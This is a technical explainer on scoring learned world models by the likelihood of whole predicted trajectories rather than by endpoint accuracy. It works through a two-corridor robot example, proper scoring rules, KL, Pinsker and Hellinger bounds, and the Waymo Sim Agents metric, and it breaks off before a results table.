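# Evaluating learned world models by trajectory likelihood rather than endpoint accuracy

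## What is the difference between scoring a world model on its path and on its endpoint?

A world model is a learned model that takes a history and a sequence of an agent's actions and predicts the states or observations that follow, sometimes with probabilities. Path scoring compares the whole prediction, from the start to a fixed last step, with what really happened. Endpoint scoring compares only the state at that last step, or an outcome determined from it, such as whether a door is open. Both methods usually pass a very good model and fail a very bad one, but their results differ for a model that reaches the right endpoint by a path the real world would not have taken.

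World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from a company that builds models of 3D environments, traces the idea of a world model to Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that people think by using a small mental model of the world. In machine learning, according to the survey *World Models* by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), an early version came from Jürgen Schmidhuber, who added a module to a controller and trained the module to predict future inputs from earlier inputs and actions. The survey defines a modern world model as a probability distribution $p_\theta$, with learned parameters $\theta$, that assigns probabilities to the next state, the next observation and the reward, given the current state and action.

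Those terms come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The state $s_t$ is a complete description of the world at time $t$, including the position and velocity of every object. The agent sees only an observation $o_t$, such as a camera frame, and responds with an action $a_t$. A policy is the rule that picks the next action from the history so far, and the horizon is the number of steps to predict or plan ahead. A trajectory, or path, is the sequence of states from the start to the horizon, given the actions taken. Robots rarely have access to the full state, so much of the work below instead compares camera frames or compressed numerical codes of frames, called latent states.

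### What an agent does with a world model

The most direct use of a world model is planning, where the agent tries out actions in the model before trying them in the world. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical planner for robots that work from images. The planner draws 300 candidate action sequences, has the model predict where each one ends, keeps the ten best and draws new candidates around them. After 30 rounds, it has evaluated 9,000 candidates for a single plan. It scores each candidate by the distance between the predicted last observation and the goal, and ignores what happens on the way. The planner therefore scores only endpoints, and these are predictions that may be wrong.

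Jia and colleagues measured how much this matters on Metaworld, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The cost was the distance to the goal, and they scored it by the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a lower cost than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The cost scored 0.94 on the frames the simulator reached, but only 0.54 on the model's predictions of those frames. The low score therefore came from the model's predictions rather than from the use of distance as the cost.

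*Physical AI* (2026), another survey, distinguishes planning with models that rank candidate actions from planning with models that generate a future goal for a separate controller to reach. Generating goals requires a controller that can reach the imagined state. Ranking actions requires a model that predicts the consequences of each action correctly, so the accuracy of a path or an endpoint matters most in this case.

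World models are also used to evaluate policies, since trials on real robots are slow and sometimes break things. In *PrimeSim*, Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran robot policies inside a video world model and found that success rates there had a correlation of 0.99 with those in a conventional physics simulator. Agents can train inside world models too. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained the Dreamer 4 agent by reinforcement learning on imagined trajectories. The agent then obtained diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task of more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without having practised in the game itself.

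### Four scores for one robot

Suppose an office robot has to reach its charging dock, and two corridors of about equal length lead there. The robot takes coarse commands such as "go to the dock", and its built-in steering always takes the left-hand corridor. The world model has to learn this steering behavior along with the rest of the building. It wrongly predicts that the robot will take the right-hand corridor, but is correct about everything else, including the robot's arrival at the dock.

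In next-step scoring, the evaluator gives the model the robot's real current state, has it predict the next one, and repeats this along a recorded trip. At the junction, the model predicts a right turn but the robot turns left, which produces a large error. The next prediction starts from the robot's real position in the left corridor, and the model correctly predicts that the robot rolls forward. The mistake shows up in only one step, so averaging over a long trip can hide it.

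Scoring the whole path makes the mistake much harder to miss. If the model runs on its own from the starting point, its predicted positions are wrong from the junction until the corridors meet again. The evaluator can instead measure the probability the model gave to the recorded trip, which will be almost zero if the model was nearly sure of turning right.

Suppose a world model predicts the right dock for a trip, but by a path that the real dynamics would not produce. This is a wrong-path success. Endpoint accuracy gives the model full marks because it compares only the predicted dock with the real one. More test trips on the same route will not reveal the error, because they all end at the same dock.

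The remaining option is to score the plans. A planner uses the model to choose a command, the robot carries it out in the real building, and the evaluator counts arrivals. Suppose the planner chooses "go to the dock" and the model predicts that the robot will take the right corridor. The robot takes the left corridor instead, but it reaches the dock, so the plan succeeds. Then someone closes the left corridor for cleaning. The model still predicts an unobstructed trip down the right corridor, so the planner issues the same command, and the robot stops at the barrier. This score therefore detects the model's mistake only if the test includes a situation in which the choice of corridor affects whether the robot arrives.

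Plan success is usually an endpoint score too, but it measures real outcomes instead of predicted ones. The research library *stable-worldmodel-v1* (2026) defines success rate as the percentage of episodes that end with the goal condition satisfied. In one task that Jia and colleagues use, a robot pushes a T-shaped block across a plane. The push counts as an object success if the block comes to rest within 20 units and 20 degrees of its goal pose, regardless of the path it took.

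### Whose history, and whose actions?

The choice of inputs also affects what any of these scores can detect. Under teacher forcing, the evaluator (or the training procedure) supplies the real history at every step, so the model never has to work from its own mistakes. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) explains that language models, which are usually trained this way, get no practice at recovering from errors because the next input is correct however wrong the last prediction was. In a free rollout, the model's predictions become its inputs. Davies and colleagues tested their model this way over 61 to 105 seconds of simulated robot video, giving it one real frame at the start and only its own generated frames after that.

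The choice also matters in training. *World Models as Group Actions* (2026) compares two versions of one training method on RECON, a robot-navigation dataset. As expected, the version trained on its own rollouts had a lower average trajectory error than the version trained with teacher forcing, both after 16 frames (0.49 against 0.60) and after 64 (1.28 against 1.43). But the spread around each average was several times the gap between them, so the result is suggestive at best.

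A test can also be open-loop, with the actions fixed in advance, or closed-loop, with a policy choosing each action from the latest frame. In a closed-loop test, a mistaken frame can therefore change what the agent does. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) describes this cycle, in which the model predicts frames from the policy's actions and the policy chooses its next actions from those frames. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) considers closed-loop planning the harder test because prediction errors and action errors then make each other worse.

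Whether a world model works from its own predictions is a separate choice from whether those predictions can affect the actions. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) gave its world model a first observation and a complete recorded sequence of actions, and let it generate the rest of the video. The rollout was free because the model worked from its own predictions, and open-loop because those predictions could not change the actions. The test covered six robot policies over 90 sessions each, and a language model judged success from the generated videos. The predicted success rates correlated with the real ones at 0.983. This suggests that an open-loop test can be good enough for comparing policies whose actions are already recorded, though it cannot show what a policy would do if it saw a wrong frame.

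"Closed-loop" has two meanings in the current literature. In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), it means that the policy acts on histories the model generated. In *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026), it means that the policy runs in the environment itself and the evaluator scores the task outcome. A policy that runs entirely inside a world model is closed-loop by the first definition but not by a strict reading of the second.

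### A divided practice and an overloaded name

Jena and colleagues catalogued 160 benchmarks for robots, embodied agents and world models. Of these, 113 score task success in a closed loop, and 43 score the quality of predictions or generated video in an open loop. Only four turn a model's predictions into executed actions and score the results. All 34 benchmarks in the category built specifically for world models are open-loop. The full count also includes benchmarks for policies, so the closed-loop majority does not mean that most world models are tested in a closed loop.

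Yu and colleagues reviewed roughly forty research papers that use world models for training, policy evaluation or planning. The two most common kinds of evidence were open-loop reconstruction of recorded futures and the final success of a policy, and many papers reported only these two. Final success also depends on the reward model, the optimizer and the data, so it is unclear from these results how much the world model itself contributed. About a dozen papers tested whether the world model ranks a fixed set of policies correctly.

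Some projects score one model both ways. The benchmark *AnyGoal* (2026) has separate commands for rollout prediction and planning, and both can use the same trained model. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) checks, in text environments, whether the predicted next observation matches the real one word for word, and separately whether an agent using the model completes its tasks.

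Part of the division comes from the name. Yu and colleagues find six kinds of system that now go by "world model", each with its own habits of evaluation:

| Kind of system | What it produces | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Action-conditioned environment model | States and rewards that follow from given actions | Policy return, value estimates, planning |
| Latent imagination model | Future states in compressed form | Rollout quality, predicted return, control |
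| Future-video predictor | Video of what comes next | Visual fidelity, meaning, physical plausibility |
| Interactive neural simulator | Frames generated in response to actions | Closed-loop rollouts, policy ranking, planning success |
| Latent predictive representation | Future embeddings, with no need for pixels | Planning, probing, transfer to other tasks |
| Synthetic-data engine or executable planner | Training examples or plans | Improvement of the policies that use them |

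World Labs instead divides the field by output, into renderers (pixels), simulators (states) and planners (actions). In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory objects that classifying models by output doesn't define what a world model is. The team sees no consensus on a definition and proposes its own, based on compressing the physical world's state transitions under limited computing power.

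Yu and colleagues distinguish between a narrow and a broad reading of "world model", which is useful for choosing between path and endpoint scoring. In the narrow reading, a world model takes actions and predicts their consequences, so its predicted path can be compared with a real one. A video generator that takes only a text prompt has no such path to be compared with, because many different videos would be correct. A planner that outputs only actions predicts no states, so it can be scored only on how well its actions turn out.

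### Two things called a trajectory score

Even within the narrow reading, "trajectory score" covers two different quantities. One is trajectory likelihood, the probability or density that the model gives to the path that really occurred:

$$\log p_\theta(s_1, \dots, s_T \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{T-1}).$$

Here $T$ is the horizon. The other is a distance between a path that the model generated, $\hat{s}_1, \dots, \hat{s}_T$, and the real one, for example the average squared error

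$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{s}_t - s_t \rVert^2.$$

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, use a distance of this second form, starting the model and the real environment from the same state and giving them the same actions. They call these "teacher forced rollouts", but only the start and the actions are shared in their formula, so the usual term would be free rollouts. A distance depends heavily on which parts of the state it includes. In their small grid world, two models had total errors within 1% of each other, but a planner reached its goal 97% of the time with one and 37% with the other. The model that worked better for planning had most of its errors on distracting objects that were irrelevant to the task.

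Likelihood and distance also differ in how they score random outcomes. Suppose the robot's steering picks one of the two corridors at random, with equal probability. A correct model gives each turn a probability of one half, and no model can achieve a better likelihood on average. But a rollout sampled from the correct model will take the corridor the robot didn't take on half of all trips, and the distance score will count each of those as a large error. A model that always predicted a path midway between the corridors, through the wall, would get a lower average squared error than the correct model.

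Published results are not always labelled as distances or likelihoods, but the units usually show which they are. Errors in metres or pixels are distances, while figures in nats, the unit of natural logarithms, are likelihoods. A model can be scored by likelihood only if it gives probabilities and not just a single predicted path.

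## How is the likelihood of a whole trajectory computed, and what does it guarantee?

A world model usually predicts one step at a time, so an evaluator has to build the likelihood of a whole path out of the probabilities of its steps. The chain rule of probability shows how. For two events it is $P(A,B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)$, and applying it at every step of a path gives

$$p_\theta(s_1,\dots,s_T \mid s_0, a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}) = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p_\theta(s_{t+1} \mid s_{0:t}, a_{0:t}),$$

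where $s_{0:t}$ stands for all the states up to time $t$ and $a_{0:t}$ for all the actions. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log p_\theta(s_1,\dots,s_T \mid s_0, a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log p_\theta(s_{t+1} \mid s_{0:t}, a_{0:t}).$$

The log loss of the path is minus this sum. Every term takes the real history as input, so trajectory likelihood is a teacher-forced score that an evaluator can compute without running rollouts.

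Trajectory scoring differs from next-step scoring in that the losses add up over the path and no single loss has an upper limit. Suppose a robot's trip has 100 steps, and a model gives a probability of 0.99 to what happened at 99 of them and 0.1 to the turn the robot took at a junction. The 99 ordinary steps add about 0.01 nats each to the loss, or 1 nat together, and the junction adds 2.3 nats. If the model had given that turn a probability of one in a million, the junction would have added 13.8 nats.

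The formula assumes that each step depends on the actions so far but not on later ones. This assumption is safe if the actions were fixed in advance. But if a policy chooses actions based on the states it observes, later actions carry information about earlier states, since a robot that brakes has probably just met an obstacle. In this case, the product is only the world model's factor in the joint probability of states and actions. The other factor is the product of the policy's action probabilities, which is the same for every world model tested and so cancels when they are compared.

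For continuous states, such as positions, the model gives densities instead of probabilities, so the loss depends on the units. Recording a position in centimetres instead of metres divides the density by 100 for each coordinate, which adds 4.6 nats to the loss per coordinate per step. The difference in loss between two models on the same data doesn't change.

### Why honest probabilities score best

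Some ways of scoring a probabilistic forecast reward exaggeration. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the condition that prevents this. Write $S(P,Q)$ for the average score of a forecast $P$ when outcomes follow $Q$, with higher scores better. The score is proper if $S(Q,Q) \ge S(P,Q)$ for every $P$ and $Q$, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $P = Q$. Under a strictly proper score, a forecaster does best on average by reporting the probabilities it actually believes. Gneiting and Raftery credit the term to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy, and trace the idea back at least to Good in 1952. They treat scores as rewards to maximize. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most of the more recent literature minimizes them instead, as is standard for log loss.

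Take a robot that turns left on 90% of trips, and a model that gives the left turn a probability $r$. The expected log loss is

$$-0.9 \log r - 0.1 \log(1-r),$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives $r = 0.9$. Compare a score that simply pays out the probability given to whatever happened. Its average is $0.9r + 0.1(1-r) = 0.1 + 0.8r$, which is highest at $r = 1$. Under that score, a model that was certain of the left turn would beat the correct one.

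The same holds for whole paths. Write $\tau$ for a path, $p$ for the real distribution over paths and $p_\theta$ for the model's. The expected log loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p}[-\log p_\theta(\tau)] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_\theta), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p}\!\left[\log\frac{p(\tau)}{p_\theta(\tau)}\right].$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how unpredictable the world is, and no model can lower it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the extra loss from the model's errors. It equals $-\mathbb{E}_p[\log(p_\theta/p)]$, which is never negative because $\log x \le x - 1$ gives $\mathbb{E}_p[\log(p_\theta/p)] \le \mathbb{E}_p[p_\theta/p - 1] \le 0$. It is zero only when $p_\theta = p$, so log loss is strictly proper.

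An evaluator observes only the sum of the entropy and the divergence, so a loss of 2 nats per trip could come from a poor model of a predictable building or a perfect model of an unpredictable one. Gneiting and Raftery therefore warn that scores are directly comparable only when the forecasts cover exactly the same situations. When two models are tested on the same trips, the entropy is the same for both, so the difference between their expected losses equals the difference between their divergences.

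Likelihoods from different models are comparable only if all the models assign them to the same observations. Models that predict in a learned code can break this condition without anyone noticing. Jiang (2024) explains in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that choosing the encoder also means choosing what the model has to predict, so a lower loss may only reflect an easier target. In the extreme case, an encoder that maps every camera frame to the same code makes the next code perfectly predictable.

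### From the path to the endpoint

The chain rule also applies to the divergence. Writing the log ratio of two path probabilities as a sum over steps, and averaging over real paths, gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}_{\text{history}\sim p}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid \text{history}_t)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid \text{history}_t)\big)\Big].$$

*Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (Xu, Yuan and Zhan, 2026) bases its analysis of sequence models on an exact identity. A model's KL divergence over the whole trajectory equals the sum of its divergences at each step, averaged over the histories that actually occur.

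An evaluator can split the path in another way, by taking the endpoint $e$ out first and leaving the rest of the path for afterwards. The chain rule works in any order, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{path}) = \mathrm{KL}(\text{endpoint}) + \mathbb{E}_{e \sim p}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\tau \mid e)\,\|\,p_\theta(\tau \mid e)\big)\Big].$$

The last term is an average of divergences, so it cannot be negative. The endpoint divergence is therefore never larger than the path divergence. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which holds for any outcome computed from the path because discarding information never makes two distributions easier to tell apart.

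A model with a nearly correct distribution over paths must therefore have a nearly correct distribution over endpoints. The converse is false, because the endpoint divergence can be zero while the last term is arbitrarily large. That term measures how wrong the model is about the path to a given endpoint, and an endpoint score does not include it.

The inequality relates a single model's path and endpoint divergences, so one model can have a better path score than another and a worse endpoint score. Suppose the robot always reaches its dock. One model describes the route perfectly but gives arrival a probability of only 0.9, for a path divergence of 0.11 nats. A second model gives arrival a probability of 1 but is badly wrong about the route. The first has the better path score, but the second has the better endpoint score and is the better choice for someone who only needs to know whether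 the robot arrives.

### The two corridors in numbers

In a variant of the office robot example, the robot's steering takes it down the left corridor on 90% of trips and the right corridor on 10%. The world model reverses these probabilities, giving 10% to left and 90% to right. Both corridors lead to the dock, so the robot always arrives, and the model always predicts that it will. Its endpoint accuracy is therefore perfect, and its endpoint log loss is zero.

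If the rest of each trip is fully predictable, the path log loss depends only on the turn. The model's expected loss is

$$-0.9\log 0.1 - 0.1\log 0.9 = 2.08 \text{ nats},$$

and the lowest possible, which a model with the real probabilities would reach, is

$$-0.9\log 0.9 - 0.1\log 0.1 = 0.33 \text{ nats}.$$

Before rounding, the gap is 1.76 nats per path. It is the KL divergence, and because the endpoints agree, all of it comes from the term that endpoint scoring omits.

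A few recorded trips are enough to expose the error. If the robot goes left on nine of ten trips, that record is $9^8$ (about 43 million) times as likely under the correct probabilities as under the model's. The ten arrivals at the dock alone are equally likely under both.

If the left corridor now contains a hazard that the robot cannot sense, such as an open loading bay, and every trip to the left ends in a fall, the robot still turns left 90% of the time. The model correctly predicts that any robot that turns left will fall, but its probabilities for the turn are still wrong.

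| | Both corridors clear | Hazard on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Real chance of reaching the dock | 100% | 10% |
| Predicted chance of reaching the dock | 100% | 90% |
| Endpoint divergence | 0 nats | 1.76 nats |
| Path divergence | 1.76 nats | 1.76 nats |

A planner using this model would predict a 90% chance of success but lose the robot nine times in ten. The endpoint divergence jumps because the endpoint now depends on which corridor the robot took. The path divergence was 1.76 nats both before and after the loading bay opened, so an evaluator could have found the error in the old logs before the change. This was possible because the error at the junction stayed the same. If the hazard had also altered the steering, the old trips would have given no information about the new situation.

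### From nats to errors about events

A divergence in nats is hard to interpret on its own. Pinsker's inequality converts it into a limit on errors about events. For any event $A$ that one can check on the path,

$$|p(A) - p_\theta(A)| \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(p, p_\theta) \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_\theta)}.$$

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. The event could be arriving at the dock, entering the left corridor, or passing within a metre of a person, and the evaluator need not choose it in advance. A bound on TV also bounds the difference in the expected value of any reward between 0 and 1 that depends on the path. Xu and colleagues use this to turn a bound on divergence into a bound on lost reward.

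With a path divergence of 0.02 nats, the model's probability for every event is within 10 percentage points of the real one. At 0.5 nats the limit is 50 points. At 2 nats it is 100 points, which guarantees nothing because two probabilities can't differ by more than that. In the corridor example the limit is 94 points, and the largest real error is 80 points, for the event that the robot goes left.

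The divergence is a sum over steps, so the bound weakens quickly on long paths. At an average of 0.01 nats per step, it excludes nothing after 200 steps. Over the 20,000 or more actions of the Minecraft diamond task, the average would have to stay below 0.0001 nats per step for the bound to exclude anything. A related inequality, due to Bretagnolle and Huber, puts the limit at $\sqrt{1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$, which never quite reaches 1 but still permits an error of 93 percentage points at 2 nats. When a bound excludes nothing, the path divergence no longer guarantees anything about the model's endpoint predictions, though they may still be excellent.

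The evaluator also knows only the log loss, not the divergence. With discrete states, the entropy cannot be negative, so the expected log loss is at least as large as the divergence and can replace it in Pinsker's inequality. The resulting bound may be very loose. For example, a perfect model of the corridor robot has a loss of 0.33 nats, which would only show that its errors are at most about 40 percentage points. With continuous states, the entropy can be negative, so the substitution fails and the evaluator needs a separate estimate of how predictable the world is.

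The most serious restriction is that all these averages are taken over the histories in the test data. If every recorded trip began with the command "go to the dock", a tiny divergence guarantees nothing about "go to the lift". According to Jiang, if a new policy visits each combination of state and action at most $C$ times as often as the test data do, the model's average one-step error under that policy is at most $C$ times as large. If the test trips use a command 1% of the time and a planner always uses it, $C$ can be 100, and a divergence of 0.001 nats per step on the test data guarantees only a divergence of at most 0.1 under the planner. If the test data never include the command, $C$ is infinite, so the bound gives no guarantee.

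### Long paths and the Hellinger distance

The bounds so far concern a finished model. Another question is how much data a learner needs to get a good path distribution, and whether longer paths need more. The clearest results come from imitation learning, where the learner copies an expert's actions from recorded trajectories. The expert and learner act in the same environment, and the learner has to estimate the policy.

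The usual analysis is based on the error rate, which is the average fraction of steps where the learner picks a wrong action, and on the assumption that any mistake can ruin the rest of the trajectory. If the total reward over $H$ steps lies between 0 and $R$, the lost reward is at most about $RH$ times the error rate. With up to one point of reward per step, $R$ equals $H$, so this bound grows with the square of the number of steps.

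Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, get rid of the factor $H$ by training with log loss and analyzing whole trajectories. Summing the log losses of the expert's actions is the same as maximum likelihood estimation over path distributions, because the environment's own probabilities are the same for every candidate policy. Suppose the learner chooses from a finite set $\Pi$ of policies that includes the expert's, and has $n$ independent trajectories. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen policy $\hat\pi$ and the expert policy $\pi^\star$ then satisfy

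$$D_H^2(P^{\hat\pi}, P^{\pi^\star}) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}, \qquad D_H^2(P,Q) = \int \big(\sqrt{dP} - \sqrt{dQ}\big)^2.$$

$D_H$ is the Hellinger distance, and the horizon does not appear in the bound. Foster and colleagues also prove that the loss of reward is at most $4R\,D_H^2$ when the expert always acts the same way in the same state.

Foster and colleagues base their proof on the probability that the two policies disagree anywhere along a trajectory. The learner loses nothing on a trajectory with no disagreement and at most $R$ on any other, so mistakes after the first don't increase the bound. The probability is the same whether the expert acts and the learner's choices are compared with the expert's, or the reverse, so they can use data from the expert's states to bound what happens in the learner's.

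Experiments tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with reward scaled so that its total did not depend on the horizon. The walker's shortfall against the expert was about the same at all horizons, and the shortfall in the game shrank slightly as the horizon grew. In simplified tests on text generation, performance was largely independent of length, though the pattern was less clear.

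Hellinger distance is useful here because KL divergence, although it corresponds directly to log loss, can be infinite even when a model is nearly correct. Suppose the robot turns back once in 10,000 trips, and a model that is otherwise correct gives this a probability of zero. The KL divergence is infinite, although the model's error in the probability of any event is at most 0.0001. The squared Hellinger distance is about 0.0001. Foster and colleagues also note that Hellinger distance is directly connected to the moment generating function of the log loss, which gives guarantees even though the loss has no upper limit. For the corridor model, $D_H^2$ is 0.8. Since $D_H$ bounds the error in the probability of any event, that error is at most 0.89, a slightly better bound than the 0.94 from Pinsker's inequality.

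The proofs use Hellinger distance, but it cannot replace log loss as the score because computing it requires the real probabilities, which the evaluator doesn't have. Gneiting and Raftery also cite a 1985 result by Nau which implies that, for continuous outcomes, no proper score ranks forecasts by their Hellinger distance from the real distribution.

The bound is independent of the horizon $H$ only if the total reward has a fixed range and the policy uses the same parameters at every step. If every step can earn a point, $R$ grows with $H$, and the loss grows in proportion to $H$ rather than $H^2$. If the policy learns a separate rule for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $H$. With an expert that acts at random, the error falls with $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of the faster $1/n$.

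The condition least likely to hold in practice is that the set of candidates includes the true distribution. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) construct cases where the best candidate is within a squared Hellinger distance of $\varepsilon^2$ of the true distribution, but minimizing log loss selects one whose squared distance is on the order of $\varepsilon^2 H$. They show that every training objective that adds up losses step by step has this weakness. A different estimator avoids it in principle but requires too much computation to be practical.

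Xu and colleagues show that, measured in KL, log-loss training comes within a constant factor of the best candidate at any horizon, provided the log ratios of real to predicted probabilities are bounded. This is compatible with the previous result, though it seems to contradict it, because a candidate can be close to the truth in Hellinger distance and far from it in KL. The best candidate's KL divergence still usually grows with the length of the path, and Xu and colleagues prove that the error from limited data must grow in proportion to $H$. None of this affects the scoring of a finished model on new trips. If training picked a poor candidate, its log loss on those trips will be higher.

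*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert whose recorded actions are sometimes replaced by noise, while the learner has to match the clean expert's reward. Once the share of noise exceeds roughly $1/H$, where $H$ is the horizon, the number of trajectories needed by a learner with only recorded data grows exponentially with $H$. Minimizing log loss still recovers the distribution that produced the records, but that distribution includes the noise. By analogy, a world model fitted to logs with faulty sensor readings would learn to predict the faults, and it would score well on new logs from the same sensors.

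### From policies to world models

Part of the imitation result also applies to world models. One fixed policy collects the data, and the learner chooses among world models instead of policies. The policy's action probabilities now cancel, so minimizing log loss is again maximum likelihood estimation over path distributions. If the candidates include the real dynamics, the same Hellinger bound follows. With a million candidates and 10,000 independent trips, there is at least a 95% chance that the chosen model's probability for every event is within about 6 percentage points of the true probability, regardless of trip length.

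That holds for the policy that collected the data, whereas the purpose of a world model is often to find a better one. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds*, cover this case. Their learner keeps every world model whose log-likelihood on the recorded data is close to the best, and picks the policy with the highest reward under the least favorable of these models. Compared with any chosen policy $\pi$, the loss of reward is at most of the order of

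$$\sqrt{\frac{C\,\mathrm{Var}_\pi \log(|\mathcal{P}|/\delta)}{K}} + \frac{C\log(|\mathcal{P}|/\delta)}{K},$$

where $K$ is the number of recorded trajectories, $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of candidate models, $\mathrm{Var}_\pi$ is the variance of the total reward under $\pi$, and $C$ measures how well the data cover the situations that $\pi$ leads to. The horizon is again absent. The bound requires that the candidates include the real dynamics, that these are the same at every step, and that the total reward lies between 0 and 1.

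$C$ is now the main source of difficulty. For a world with finitely many states, the paper gives an example in which the data-collecting policy reaches every combination of state and action, at every step, with probability at least $\rho$. With enough trajectories, $C$ is then at most $2/\rho$. In a building with 1,000 equally common combinations, $\rho$ is 1/1,000 and the limit on $C$ is 2,000, so the learner may need 2,000 times as much data as with $C = 1$. The horizon is no longer in the formula, but a long task that visits many different places will usually be harder to cover.

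Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, obtain a similar result for a learner that can gather its own data. The learner uses the expert's demonstrations to infer what to reward, and fits a world model to its own interactions by maximum likelihood. With the total reward again limited to 1, the number of interactions it needs depends explicitly on the horizon only through logarithmic factors. The bound replaces $C$ with a measure of how hard the set of candidate models is to explore.

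These theorems apply only to models that output probabilities and learn by maximum likelihood. Jiang observed in 2024 that very few papers in deep reinforcement learning trained their world models this way. Most used a model that predicts a single next state and minimized the distance between that prediction and the real next state, which does not generally make the total variation distance small. One exception is a model whose prediction is the mean of a Gaussian with known, fixed noise. Squared error then equals the log loss up to a constant and a scale factor, and the guarantees apply if the real noise has the same form.

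## How is trajectory likelihood estimated when a model gives only samples or point predictions?

The chain-rule formula requires the probability that the model assigned to each real step, but many world models don't output probabilities. A video model produces frames, a latent model produces vectors, and a simulator written as ordinary code may return a single next state. An evaluator has to estimate the likelihood from these outputs.

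If the model's rollouts vary, the evaluator can estimate an outcome's probability as the fraction of rollouts in which it occurs. Suppose the office robot's world model generates 32 trips and 29 of them take the left corridor. The estimated probability of a left turn is 29/32, or 0.91. If the real robot turned left, the estimated log loss for that turn is 0.10 nats.

Counting matching rollouts doesn't work for whole paths. With speeds sorted into 20 bins, an 80-step record of speed can take $20^{80}$ forms, or about $10^{104}$, so none of the 32 rollouts is likely to match the real record. One method uses teacher forcing and samples only the next state, which estimates each factor in the chain rule. This requires fresh samples at every step and direct access to the model. Another method compares a few features of free rollouts with the same features of the real path. It needs only finished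 rollouts, but it doesn't estimate the probability of the path.

### The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge

The main example of feature scoring comes from Waymo, a self-driving car company that tests its software in simulated traffic. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes a public competition to simulate that traffic realistically. A model receives a map and about one second of recorded movement. It then simulates up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians for eight seconds, in steps of a tenth of a second, using its earlier output as input for later steps. Entrants upload 32 rollouts for each of about 45,000 test scenes.

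Ideally, the organizers would compute the log-likelihood of the recorded eight seconds. Montali and colleagues give two reasons why they can't: a whole scene has too many dimensions, and the entrants submit only samples. The organizers therefore reduce each scene to nine features:

- **Motion:** linear speed, linear acceleration, angular speed and angular acceleration.
- **Interaction:** distance to the nearest object, collisions, and time to collision at current speeds.
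- **Map:** distance to the road edge, and whether the road user left the road.

For each road user and feature, the evaluation software builds a histogram of the simulated values and looks up the probability of the recorded value at each step. With $k_t$ as the bin that contains the recorded value at step $t$, and $\hat P(k)$ as the share of simulated values in bin $k$, the feature's score is

$$m = \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \hat P(k_t)\Big).$$

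This score is the geometric mean of the probabilities, so higher is better and the maximum is 1. *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield et al., 2026) gives the formula with 20 bins and extends the mean over all road users in the scene. The total score is a weighted average over features and scenes. In 2023, collisions and road departures had twice the weight of the other features.

### A histogram by hand

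Take one car, four steps and three speed bins. The 32 rollouts supply 128 speeds, of which 32 are slow, 64 medium and 32 fast, so the histogram gives probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The recorded car was slow, medium, medium and then fast. Its speed score is

$$(0.25 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.25)^{1/4} = 0.35.$$

Suppose a simulator copies the recorded car exactly in all 32 rollouts. Its histogram is the same, so it also scores 0.35. No histogram can do better on this recording, because log loss is proper and this histogram equals the recorded frequencies.

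A simulator that played the speeds in reverse order would also score 0.35. The acceleration feature would detect this reversal, but it cannot distinguish braking in the 2nd second from braking in the 6th. Montali and colleagues accepted this limitation so that simulators would not have to reproduce the exact timing of each maneuver. As a result, replaying the recorded future 32 times scored only 0.722 in the official test.

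Waymo's *Sim Agents* page describes a separate histogram for each step, but the formula from Ahmadi and colleagues pools all the steps, as in the example. The replay's score of 0.722 supports pooling, since separate histograms would have given it a score close to 1.

### Displacement error

Motion forecasters usually measure distance instead. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between predicted and real positions over the path, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step:

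$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat x_t - x_t\rVert, \qquad \mathrm{FDE} = \lVert \hat x_T - x_T\rVert.$$

FDE is therefore an endpoint score. With several rollouts, minADE is the ADE of the closest one. These are some of the 2023 results, after the organizers corrected the collision and off-road calculations that December:

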